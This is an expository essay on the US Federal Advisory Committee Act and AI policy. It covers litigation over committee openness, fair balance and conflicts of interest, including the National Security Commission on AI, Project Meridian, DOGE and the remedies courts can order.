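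Agencies can also avoid the Act by using contractors. vLex's *Food Chemical News v. Young* describes a privately chosen panel that worked for a scientific federation hired by the FDA. The panel was to report to the federation, which would then report to the FDA. The D.C. Circuit held that the Act did not cover the panel. The panel's first meeting, in January 1989, was partly closed.

In 1997, an EPA contractor assembled a panel of experts on benzene, a toxic chemical. An EPA employee opened the meeting, introduced the experts and repeated the agency's questions. Daniel Byrd, who regularly attended EPA meetings on air pollutants, sued. Both sides agreed that the panel had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act if the Act covered it. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Byrd v. EPA* (1999) that it did not, because the EPA had neither established nor controlled the panel. Byrd had received the panelists'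 written notes four months after the meeting. An agency that paid a consultancy to convene AI developers could make the same argument, provided the consultancy really chose the participants.

Classified work is the hardest to follow from outside. The President can dispense with public notice of meetings for national security reasons, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees from the Act altogether. An ordinary department cannot exempt its own committees. If it wanted a committee to examine how well a model could attack military networks, it could close those sessions but would still have to file a charter, so competitors and critics would know the committee existed even if they never learned what the model could do.

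### Members who could not see the papers

In *Cummock v. Gore* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that a member of an advisory committee has a right to take full part in its work, which includes seeing the material its other members see. Victoria Cummock, whose husband died in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, served on a White House commission on aviation safety chaired by Vice President Gore. She disagreed with its final report in 1997 and complained that she had not received information available to other members. The trial court ruled against her, but the D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that the government could not use FOIA's fifth exemption against her as if she were a member of the public. In its opinion (available on FindLaw), the court noted that Congress had feared committees dominated by industry and other special interests.

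Matthew Dunlap, Maine's secretary of state, relied on that ruling in 2017. He was one of the few Democrats on President Trump's commission on election integrity, and said its leaders were working without him. That December, a federal judge in *Dunlap v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity* ordered the commission to give him the documents he needed to take part. Trump dissolved the commission less than two weeks later. Dunlap got thousands of pages in the summer of 2018, after a second order, but by then it was too late to influence the commission's work.

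The two cases matter for any committee that adds a lone critic to a group of companies. If staff send the real draft to the companies first, the critic has a good legal claim, but the committee may finish its report before the critic wins.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

In 2018 Congress created a 15-member commission to recommend how the United States should develop AI for security and defence. Members of Congress chose most of the commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the rest. The commission included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so a company with cloud computing or AI to sell to the Pentagon had a good chance of having an executive on the body advising the Pentagon about AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chairman, and his investments in AI companies raised a separate question about conflicts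 of interest.

The full commission met every other month and its working groups met monthly. The commission received more than 100 briefings, but published no notices, agendas or minutes for its early meetings. In September 2019 EPIC asked for its records and for access to future meetings. The commission acknowledged the request and did nothing more, so EPIC sued two weeks later.

Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure, but ruled later that year that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was an agency under FOIA and had to answer requests for its records. The government's lawyers then relied on that ruling in the commission's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (2020), arguing that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. FOIA protects an agency's internal deliberations, while the Federal Advisory Committee Act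 opens a committee's drafts to the public, so they said no body could obey both laws. They added that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would exempt the commission from the Act in any case.

McFadden rejected both arguments on 1 June 2020 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia case *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He pointed out that Congress had set up a "commission" to give the President "recommendations", which is almost exactly how the Act defines an advisory committee. The same statute had expressly exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from the Act, so Congress knew how to write an exemption and had not written one for the AI commission.

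McFadden also reasoned that FOIA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act conflicted less than the government claimed. A body can comply with both, since FOIA requires it to hand over existing records on request and the Act requires it to announce meetings and publish papers as it goes along. The commissioners had other jobs, met irregularly and served a temporary organization, so he found that they were neither permanent nor part-time employees in the Act's sense. He held that EPIC was entitled to an order for public notice, open meetings and access to records.

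He left open whether the commission, as an agency, could claim FOIA's fifth exemption. If it could, it might be able to withhold drafts that an ordinary advisory committee would have to publish, so being subject to both FOIA and advisory committee law could make a body less open in that respect.

The account of the public meetings and released records that followed comes from EPIC, which won the case, and it does not show how much the disclosures changed the commission's advice. The timing suggests that their effect was limited. The commission had met behind closed doors since at least March 2019, and its final report was due in March 2021, so outsiders could follow only about the last nine months of a two-year inquiry. They could comment on recommendations, but the commissioners had already spent more than a year deciding which problems to work on.

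### Does publicity stop people from speaking frankly?

Defenders of closed meetings usually argue that people are more honest in private. A developer's head of safety may hesitate to admit that a safeguard fails if rivals and reporters are in the room. Members may also read out prepared positions in an open meeting and save the real discussion for a phone call, so the public learns little. In the AI commission case, the government made the related argument that agencies cannot function properly unless their internal deliberations are protected.

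Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which is outside the Act. In 1993 it agreed to publish transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat also found more conformity among newer members in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), but they found that those members came better prepared and that, on balance, their contributions became more informative.

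Publicity probably makes people more guarded, but it can also make them prepare more carefully. The comparison with central bankers is imperfect, because they worry about their reputations, while company executives also worry about competitors, lawsuits and share prices. The Act addresses part of this worry by letting committees close meetings that would reveal trade secrets. It offers no such protection to an executive who wants to tell officials privately that a proposed rule is too strict, and outsiders have the most reason to want to hear that conversation.

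There is some evidence that openness drives committees' discussions elsewhere. The Drone Advisory Committee used closed subcommittees, and critics have complained that members can do business by email under the preparatory-work exclusion. Neither example proves that publicity was the cause, since small groups are also a convenient way to write a report. Discussions can move out of public meetings only because GSA's rules allow some committee work to be done in private.

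The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, examined the Act in 2011. Its recommendations aimed to reduce procedural burdens, clarify the Act's scope and increase transparency. To deal with the email problem, it proposed letting committees deliberate in a moderated online forum that would stay open for a period of time, so that the public could read what members wrote between meetings. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, GSA had not adopted the idea by 2024, and the 2025 rules do not include it.

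GAO's 2020 review identified the simpler practice of limiting members' contact with agency officials outside committee meetings. This would be hard to sustain for a committee of AI developers, because the same officials may need to call the developers about a security flaw or a model test. The officials could limit those calls to the flaw or test and discuss any draft rule only in committee meetings, but the public would have to trust them to do so.

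## How membership is balanced and conflicts of interest are handled

If five AI developers advised the Commerce Department, a charter and open meetings would let outsiders watch, but all the advice would still come from the developers. The Act therefore also regulates committee membership, which must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented and the functions to ...". It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence on the advice by the official who appoints the members or by "any special interest". The Act defines none of these terms and sets no quotas.

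### What has to be balanced

Suppose the department wants a committee on testing frontier models before release. It could try to balance the membership in several ways:

- By views, with some members who favour mandatory tests and some who oppose them. Five developers could pass this test on their own if they disagreed with one another.
- By interests, with members from the hospitals, banks and small software firms that would suffer if a dangerous model got out, as well as from the companies that would pay for the tests.
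- By expertise, with people who know how to attack a network, design an experiment or run a large model. They might all work for developers, or none of them might.

The Act mentions points of view and functions, but not interests. GSA has long gone further, advising agencies to consider a cross-section of people who are "directly affected, interested, and qualified". An agency can achieve one kind of balance and not another, and it usually has to decide which matters most for the committee's job.

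The way a committee's function is described can decide whether its membership counts as balanced. In the early 1980s President Reagan asked a committee of business executives to look for waste in federal spending. Groups representing people on food aid sued because nobody on the committee spoke for the recipients of the programmes it was reviewing. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983). It accepted that the committee's function was to apply private-sector management skills to government, and that executives were suited to this.

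An agency can use the same reasoning to limit who it has to appoint. It can fill a committee with engineers if the charter is to assess how reliably a test measures hacking ability. But if the committee is chartered to advise on which models a company should be allowed to release, the engineers' employers have an obvious stake in the answer, and so does everyone the models might harm. The difficult case is a committee that is chartered to assess the test but spends its time on which models should be released.

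### Representatives and special government employees

Agencies also decide in what capacity each member serves. A representative member speaks for an outside organization or a recognizable group, such as an industry, a trade union or patients with a disease. The government expects representatives to be partial, so most federal conflict-of-interest rules do not apply to them. A special government employee is a temporary or part-time federal appointee who owes the government independent judgment and is normally expected to work no more than 130 days a year.

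An agency is supposed to choose a member's status based on the advice it wants. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, set out the main signs of each status in a 1982 opinion. Someone the agency pays for individual expertise is normally a special government employee, while someone whom an outside group recommends and who presents that group's position is normally a representative.

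An executive of a frontier developer who owns $2 million of its shares can sit on the testing committee as an industry representative, argue that the tests are too expensive and vote against them, all without filing a federal financial disclosure. If the department instead appoints the executive as an independent expert, a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies. It bars federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their employer, spouse or minor child.

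A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a discrete and identifiable class of them. A testing rule for the few companies that train frontier models probably qualifies, but advice on whether the country should spend more on science probably affects too many people in too many ways to qualify. The statute therefore restricts members less when their committee's subject is broader, even if some of them stand to gain a great deal.

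The ethics rules also contain an exemption that lets special government employees on advisory committees work on a matter of general application if it affects their outside employer only as one member of a class. The executive's salary would therefore probably not prevent the executive from discussing a rule that covered all frontier developers alike. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer, so the executive would have to sell the shares, stay out of the discussion or get a waiver.

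The appointing official can grant an advisory committee member a conflict-of-interest waiver after reviewing the member's financial disclosure. The official must certify in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request a copy of the waiver, but the member's disclosure form is usually confidential. This test gives officials wide discretion in AI, because few people have trained a frontier model and most of them own part of a company that does, so an official could truthfully certify that nearly any of them was needed.

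### What GAO found in 2004

In *Federal Advisory Committees: Additional Guidance Could Help Agencies Better Ensure Independence and Balance* (2004), GAO reported that the departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had wrongly appointed people as representatives when they wanted the members' own expert advice. The agencies therefore did not review those members for conflicts of interest. GAO also found that agencies did not always collect enough information about members' backgrounds to judge whether a committee was balanced.

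The Office of Government Ethics responded in 2004 and 2005 with new guidance that told agencies to identify the group each representative spoke for, and warned them not to classify members as representatives to avoid the ethics rules. Agencies now also commonly write a membership balance plan, which explains what perspectives a committee needs and how the agency will find them. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have tightened the rules on appointing and classifying members, but it did not become law. The agency that wants a particular person on a committee still makes the first decision about that person's status.

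The distinction also determined how the government treated lobbyists. The Obama administration barred registered lobbyists from advisory committees in 2010, and several who wanted to serve on trade committees sued. After the D.C. Circuit revived their case in *Autor v. Pritzker* (2014), the White House budget office narrowed the ban to people serving in an individual capacity, so lobbyists could return as representatives. Their interests are at least clear, since people are unlikely to mistake a trade association's lobbyist for a neutral expert, but this gives no protection against capture if every representative on the committee comes from the same industry.

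### Can judges decide what is fair?

In the late 1980s the Agriculture Department set up a committee to advise on standards for bacteria in food. Several of its members worked for food companies, and none came from a consumer group. Public Citizen sued, and the three D.C. Circuit judges who decided *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989) each wrote a separate opinion.

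Judge Silberman, who later wrote the ruling on the Clinton health task force, thought courts should not hear such claims at all. He reasoned that the possible points of view on any subject were "virtually infinite", so choosing among them was a political judgment. Judge Friedman applied the standard but found that the committee met it, because its work was technical and could be done without a consumer advocate. Judge Edwards would have ruled for Public Citizen. Decisions about how much contamination to tolerate affect the people who eat the food, and he did not think scientific language made their viewpoint irrelevant.

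Public Citizen lost by two votes to one, although two of the three judges were willing to assess the balance. The case left later courts free to assess balance or refuse to do so.

Ten years later, in *Cargill v. United States* (1999), the complaint came from mining companies, which objected to the board of scientists reviewing a planned government study of diesel exhaust and lung disease in miners. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that judges could apply the fair-balance standard, but it ruled against the companies because peer review calls for scientific skill and the industry had no right to a seat. This was much the same reasoning that Friedman had used to keep consumer advocates off a technical committee.

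A federal judge in Seattle went furthest in enforcing balance, in *Northwest Ecosystem Alliance v. Office of the United States Trade Representative* (1999). Two committees that advised the government on trade in wood and paper had only industry members. The judge ordered the government to appoint at least one environmental representative to each, because trade in forest products affects forests. A similar suit would probably fail there today. In a 2008 case brought by health groups seeking seats on other trade committees, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the Seattle court, held that the law gave judges no meaningful standard for deciding what balance required.

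Two appeals courts ruled the other way in 2020, holding that judges could review an EPA policy on who could serve on its advisory committees. The policy barred scientists who held EPA research grants but not scientists paid by industry. The First Circuit allowed a fair-balance challenge to proceed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*. The D.C. Circuit reinstated another challenge in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, objecting in particular that EPA had not explained why it was departing from government-wide ethics rules that let grant holders serve.

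Later that year Judge John Bates in Washington ruled that a policing commission formed by Attorney General William Barr failed the test. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organization, had brought the case. Bates wrote that he was "hard pressed to think of a starker example" of non-compliance. The commission was studying broad questions about policing in America, but all its members came from law enforcement, with none from a civil rights group, a community organization or the criminal defence bar.

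Silberman was right that no formula can determine whether a committee needs two critics or four. But judges can recognize a committee with no critics, and most successful challenges have involved such committees. Plaintiffs do worse when the agency can describe the committee's work as technical, as it often can with AI.

### The vaccine committee

Most fair-balance cases concern missing viewpoints. *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy* tested whether a committee can also be unbalanced because its members lack the relevant expertise.

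The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should get and when. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members, saying that conflicts of interest had damaged public trust in the committee. Several of the replacements he chose had criticized vaccines or vaccine policy. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups soon challenged the new committee in federal court in Boston.

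Judge Brian Murphy ruled in March 2026 that the reconstituted committee probably violated the Act. He found that, even on a generous reading, only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended the appointments of 13 members and the votes the new committee had taken. The ruling was preliminary, and the health department said it expected a higher court to overturn it.

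The reasoning relies on the second half of the Act's standard, the "functions to be performed". A committee whose function is to assess evidence about vaccines needs members who can assess it, whatever their opinions. By the same logic, a committee that sets tests for frontier models could be unlawfully unbalanced if too few of its members understood the models. That would give an agency a legal reason to include developers' current or former staff.

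Kennedy's stated reason for the dismissals also points to a tension between balancing a committee and keeping it free of conflicts of interest. The people with the most experience of a technology often have financial ties to it. A committee may lack the expertise it needs if the agency excludes everyone with a tie, but may consist of interested parties if the agency accepts every tie.

### Technology committees

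Congress addressed balance in the law that created the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President and the White House's AI office. The law calls for members from universities, companies in different sectors, federal laboratories and civil society, and specifically mentions civil rights and disability rights organizations. The Commerce Department named the first 27 members in April 2022, and developers were far from a majority. James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic served alongside Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, and the law professor Frank Pasquale, a critic of the power of large technology companies.

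The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology looked very different in 2026. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 and named its first 13 members in March 2026:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, whose companies train frontier models;
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, which sell the chips those models run on;
- Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, which supply data centres or the machines in them;
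- the investors Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam;
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who run nuclear energy companies;
- John Martinis, a Nobel prize-winning physicist who also co-founded a quantum computing company.

All of these people know a great deal about technology, and their interests conflict on some questions. For example, Nvidia wants to sell more chips, while Meta would like to pay less for them. But most of them have the same financial interest in whether the government restricts AI development. The list included nobody from a trade union, a consumer group or an organization that studies AI's risks. It also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, so it didn't fully represent frontier developers either.

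The council advises on science and technology policy in general, so its membership is harder to defend as a technical team. This breadth also weakens the conflict-of-interest statute, because general advice about AI policy may not count as a "particular matter". David Sacks, an investor and the council's co-chair, had already received waivers in 2025 for his cryptocurrency and AI interests while working as a White House adviser.

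Eric Schmidt's chairmanship of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence raised the same difficulty earlier. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. One was an early personal investment in Beacon, a logistics start-up, about five months after his appointment. The commission's final report in 2021 urged the government to raise spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

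CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule, and he may well have believed everything the report recommended. A call for more research funding across a whole field probably falls outside the conflict statute. The more serious problem was that the public could not see the chairman's financial disclosures while the commission was working, so readers could not take his investments into account when judging his advice.

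### Project Meridian

A dispute that began in autumn 2026 raises nearly all of these questions. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum commissioning Project Meridian to identify the weapons and technology that American forces should develop. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same day that the memo names AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology as the fields that will change how wars are fought. The project's findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex.

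Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich co-direct the study. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and SpaceX absorbed his frontier AI company, xAI, earlier in 2026. Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Gingrich is a former Speaker of the House. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, oversees the project, and a team of academic, policy and industry experts supports the co-directors. The group first met on the day Hegseth announced it, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026).

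On 2 November three watchdog organizations, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sued the department, Hegseth and Michael in federal court in Washington. In their *Complaint* (2026), they argue that Meridian is a "prototypical advisory committee" that has already met at least twice without a charter or public access. They object that Musk, Luckey and other members have financial stakes in what the study recommends, and that no member is there to raise the risks and costs of relying on AI in war. Public Citizen campaigns on those risks, and POGO employs a specialist in military spending, so both can point to a viewpoint that the panel lacks.

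The department's most promising defence rests on the role of MITRE, a non-profit organization that runs research centres for the government. Hegseth wrote in his memo that Michael would commission the work through a partner organization, which he did not name. MITRE announced on 2 October that it would lead the project, and the department has said that a MITRE-run centre will manage the study and write the final report. In Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, said that the department was trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service".

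That defence worked for EPA in *Byrd*, where a contractor had assembled the benzene panel. The facts here look worse for the government because Hegseth commissioned the study, set its task and deadline, and announced its three leaders himself. Under *VoteVets*, that may be enough to establish a committee. If MITRE independently chose the supporting experts, the department would have a better argument about them than about the co-directors. A court might also ask whether MITRE's staff or the co-directors decide what the report recommends.

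Hegseth gave the department's lawyers another possible argument when he announced the project. Stanciuc quotes him as telling troops that it "is not about developing new strategies or new policies". If the study only identifies useful technology, the department could call the group's function technical and its membership appropriate, as the food committee's defenders did in 1989. That argument is difficult to make because the group's task under the memo includes proposing "actionable solutions" for developing, testing and fielding weapons. According to the complaint, such advice could influence a military budget of $1.5 trillion.

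If the court reaches the question of balance, it will probably have to choose between two comparisons. The department can compare weapons engineers advising on future warfare to microbiologists advising on food safety. The plaintiffs can say that a panel of weapons makers and their allies deciding what the Pentagon needs is like a panel of police officers deciding what policing needs. The plaintiffs' comparison seems closer, because the food committee's members did not sell the tests they were recommending. Its weakness is that the government has not yet had to show who all of Meridian's members are or what each believes.

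The members' legal status is also unclear. The Dispute Index reports that the department did not say whether Musk and Luckey are special government employees or contractors. If they are special government employees, 18 U.S.C. 208 applies to them, and their shareholdings could prevent them from working on parts of the study unless the department granted waivers. The waiver for advisory committee members is available only if the group is an advisory committee, and the department would have to deny that it is one to avoid the Act. The department could still use the general waiver, but an official would have to find that the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the work. That finding would be hard to justify for the founder of a weapons company who is advising on weapons. If the two men are contractors, the statute does not apply to them, and any limits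 on their conflicts depend largely on their contracts.

The plaintiffs asked the court on 16 November to intervene before the January deadline. POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, released the next day, describes a motion to preserve the group's records, cancel Hegseth's memo, stop the group's work until it complies with the Act and bar the Pentagon from relying on the recommendations. The motion is the latest reported step in the case, and no ruling or government response had been made public by early December. The plaintiffs need a decision soon because the study is more than half finished and the Pentagon can use its advice as soon as the report arrives.

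## What lawsuits can achieve

The organizations suing over Project Meridian have asked for most of what a court can order. Courts regularly make agencies hand over a committee's records, but they rarely forbid an agency to use the committee's advice. A plaintiff who wants either remedy must first show a right to sue, often while the committee is still at work.

### Getting into court

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court order would probably repair. Plaintiffs suing under the Act usually claim as their injury that the government denied them information or denied their side representation.

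A denial of information is fairly easy to show. In the 1989 case about the American Bar Association's committee, the Supreme Court held that people are injured if they cannot examine a committee's work to the extent the Act allows. They were injured even though everyone else was shut out too and the committee might lawfully have closed some of its meetings. If five AI developers met every month to advise the Commerce Department, a civil liberties group that asked for the minutes and was refused could almost certainly sue.

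Plaintiffs have more trouble with claims about representation, because they must show that the committee should have reflected their interests, and some courts will not judge balance at all. Two people sued over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation led by Elon Musk, after applying to join it and receiving no answer. They said they wanted to correct its lack of balance, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lentini v. Department of Government Efficiency*.

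Plaintiffs also need a law that lets them sue, because the Act contains no provision for private lawsuits. Most use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review final agency actions. That law does not cover the President, so plaintiffs challenging a White House group often depend on mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty. Mandamus works better against a missing charter than against an unbalanced committee, because officials must file a charter but have broad discretion over whom to appoint.

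### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, and three coalitions sued the same day. The plaintiffs included Public Citizen, a federal employees' union and the American Public Health Association. They argued that DOGE was an advisory committee that lacked a charter, balanced membership and open meetings.

The union and other groups that dropped their DOGE lawsuit had relied on statements by Trump and Musk that DOGE would consist of outsiders giving advice. Trump's order instead turned an existing White House office, the US Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service, and Musk became a special government employee. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, said in Bloomberg Law's *Union, Groups Drop DOGE Lawsuit Based on Federal Advisory Law* (2025) that this change had made the claims moot, leaving nothing for a court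 to decide.

Public Citizen's coalition withdrew in March 2025 to concentrate on other DOGE cases, and the public health association's coalition withdrew in May without giving a reason. The third coalition stayed in court, arguing that an advisory committee called DOGE existed separately from the renamed office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Trump* records that Judge Jia Cobb denied its request for early discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. In April the government asked her to dismiss the case. It argued that:

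- the Act gives private parties no right to sue;
- the plaintiffs had not described a group with a fixed membership that gave collective advice;
- no agency had taken a final action;
- a ruling would intrude on the President's power to take advice.

Cobb had not ruled by late July 2026, 18 months after the plaintiffs sued.

Discovery is especially hard to get from those close to the President, as the plaintiffs in the Cheney case found in 2004. Yet plaintiffs need it, because whether the Act applies depends on who belonged to a group and what they did, and the government holds those records. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review a ruling that allowed limited discovery into whether DOGE is an agency under FOIA (Law360, *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*). FOIA is a different law, but the decision could affect how much evidence anyone can get about a White House group.

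A suit against ordinary departments has made more progress. Trump had ordered every agency to set up its own DOGE team, and in March 2025 the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental organization, sued the Interior Department, three other departments and EPA. It later added claims under FOIA. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of Interior* reports that Judge Randolph Moss twice refused early discovery, but addressed the lack of evidence by making the agencies file their official records on the teams and setting deadlines for them to answer the FOIA requests.

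The Center for Biological Diversity complained that the official records contained only personnel and appointment documents. The FOIA releases were more useful, and Judge Moss let the Center rewrite its complaint based on them. In the new complaint, the Center argued that some of the records supported its claim under the Act, but that the agencies had withheld too much under FOIA's exemptions (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026). The government moved to dismiss again in April 2026, and Moss had not ruled by early July.

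Moss's approach avoids a dispute over discovery, but it makes the plaintiff prove its case with whatever records it can get under FOIA. Because FOIA exempts many internal records, an agency can lawfully withhold evidence that it was running a committee.

### What a court can order after the committee has gone

A court can order an agency to release a committee's records, open its meetings or change its membership. It can also declare that the agency broke the law. Judges have done all of these things. For example, EPIC won an order opening the AI commission's meetings, and a court suspended appointments to the vaccine committee.

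An agency can defeat some of these remedies by dissolving the committee, since nobody can then attend its meetings or join it. But the records still exist, and the Energy Department had to release the Climate Working Group's emails even after dissolving the group.

A declaration can also be useful, even though it does not make the agency do anything, because critics can cite it whenever the agency relies on the committee's work. The climate lawsuit was probably part of the reason EPA did not rely on the group's report in its final repeal.

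### Stopping an agency from using advice

A use injunction goes further by forbidding an agency to rely on advice obtained in breach of the Act. The best-known example concerns the Alabama sturgeon, a river fish that the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list as endangered in June 1993. The service assembled nine scientists to review the evidence, choosing none of the six people suggested by members of Congress from Alabama. It planned to ask each scientist for an individual report but, shortly before they met, asked for a joint one instead.

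A coalition of 34 businesses and other organizations feared that the listing would eliminate thousands of jobs. That October it warned the service about the Act, and it then sued to stop the scientists' report. On the day the coalition sued, the service announced in a press release that the scientists supported the listing. By 22 December the trial judge had permanently barred the service from publishing the report or using it in the listing decision.

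In *Alabama-Tombigbee Rivers Coalition v. Department of Interior* (1994), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the order. The government admitted that it had not followed the Act but called the breach minor and accidental. The judges replied that the public must be able to watch and comment while a committee is working, and that any weaker remedy would be "tantamount to nothing".

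The service withdrew the proposed listing several months later, saying it had too little information to show that the fish still existed, as the Eleventh Circuit recounted in a later case. It listed the sturgeon in 2000. The injunction did not prevent the listing, but it may have helped delay it by several years.

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious in a dispute over the forests of California's Sierra Nevada. The Forest Service had set up a three-year scientific study of the region that cost about $7 million. A timber industry association sued in 1995 to stop the service from relying on the study. In *California Forestry Association v. United States Forest Service* (1996), the court agreed that the study team was an advisory committee and that the service had broken the Act.

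The appeals court did not order a use injunction, though, and sent that question back to the trial court. If the service could not use the study, it might have to pay for another one, which would defeat the Act's aim of reducing waste. The team had also opened at least some of its meetings and sent information to 87 contacts, including the association suing.

Two years later the same court made these injunctions harder to get. The Energy Department had paid the National Academy of Sciences to convene 15 scientists to review the department's nuclear fusion research. Their review included plans for the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California that would cost more than $1 billion. The committee met six times in late 1996, mostly in closed sessions because the briefings were classified.

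The department and the academy had assumed that the Act did not apply. Animal welfare organizations had sued in May 1994 to get into another academy committee's meetings. In that case, *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Shalala*, the D.C. Circuit ruled in January 1997 that the Act did apply. Five weeks later, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organization, and three other plaintiffs sued over the fusion committee. By then the scientists had finished meeting and were writing their report.

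The trial judge took only 19 days to cut off the committee's funding and bar the department from using its work. Six days later, the department announced that it would build the laboratory anyway. The committee had already told it in December that there was no technical reason to wait.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Pena* (1998), the D.C. Circuit reversed the use injunction and called it "the remedy of last resort". The court doubted that the plaintiffs had standing to ask for one, because their main complaint was that they had been denied information, and a ban on using the report would not give them any documents. Some plaintiffs lived near the laboratory and might have standing if they could show that use of the report would expose them to more hazardous emissions.

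Even for a plaintiff with standing, the D.C. Circuit told trial judges to consider several other points:

- whether the plaintiff sued promptly, or the government caused the delay;
- how much money and useful work an injunction would waste;
- whether the breach affected the committee's findings;
- whether the agency had tried to involve the public and screen members for conflicts of interest;
- whether the public would get another chance to comment before the agency acted.

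The judges thought that closed meetings mattered less when the subject was classified, because the public could not have attended anyway. This reasoning would help an agency defend a committee that mostly discussed how well AI models can break into military networks. An agency writing a testing rule could point to the later public comment period, but that defense is weaker if the committee has already settled the main questions, since outsiders would be commenting on a nearly finished rule.

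The Eleventh and D.C. Circuits disagree mainly about the remedy's purpose. The Eleventh Circuit wanted to make agencies obey the Act in future, while the D.C. Circuit wanted to repair the particular plaintiff's injury. The D.C. Circuit's approach keeps useful research from being thrown away over a procedural mistake, but an agency can often keep the advice if it finishes the report before anyone sues. NRDC was back in court in October 2000, challenging other committees that advised on the laser laboratory's construction (*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*).

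### The tobacco companies' lawsuit

Industry groups brought the sturgeon and Sierra Nevada cases, and cigarette makers later used conflict-of-interest rules against a public health committee. Congress told the FDA in 2009 to set up a 12-member tobacco committee, which would report on menthol cigarettes. In 2011 the committee concluded that menthol increases smoking, particularly among teenagers, African Americans and people on low incomes.

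Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds sued that year over three of the members. All three had testified against tobacco companies, charging as much as $50,000 to $60,000 in a single case, and were due to testify again. They also had financial ties to drug companies whose products help people stop smoking.

In July 2014 a trial judge in Washington ruled that these were conflicts of interest. He ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and barred the agency from using the menthol report, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Lorillard v. United States Food & Drug Administration*. He called the report "at a minimum, suspect, and, at worst, untrustworthy" (quoted in Cormier and Clissold, 2016, *DC Circuit Vacates District Court Regarding TPSAC*).

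The companies lost on appeal in *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016), where the D.C. Circuit held that they had no standing. The FDA had not issued a rule on menthol and might never do so, and the companies could object to the report if the agency proposed one. They had no evidence that the three scientists had misused confidential company information or shaped the report to help their own work as witnesses. The court therefore did not decide whether the scientists had conflicts of interest.

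The first ruling changed the committee before a court overturned it. *Court overturns tobacco company victory over FDA on menthols* (Perrone, 2016) reports that four members had resigned or been removed in 2015. By suing, the companies thus helped to push out members of a committee that had criticized their product.

The companies had a reasonable point that a scientist who earns fees from lawsuits against an industry has a financial interest, just as an industry consultant does. But their lawyer conceded in court that they might have had no claim if the FDA had granted the three members waivers. An agency that wants experts who have worked against an industry can therefore reduce its legal risk by granting them waivers.

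The appeal ruling also worried people who wanted stricter enforcement. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* that blocking such suits would end meaningful enforcement of the laws on impartial advice. That overstates the effect, because companies can still challenge a final rule and anyone can still sue for records. Public Citizen, which had challenged the food committee's membership in the 1980s, sided with the FDA on a different point, arguing that judges should not assess experts' scientific views to decide whether a committee is balanced.

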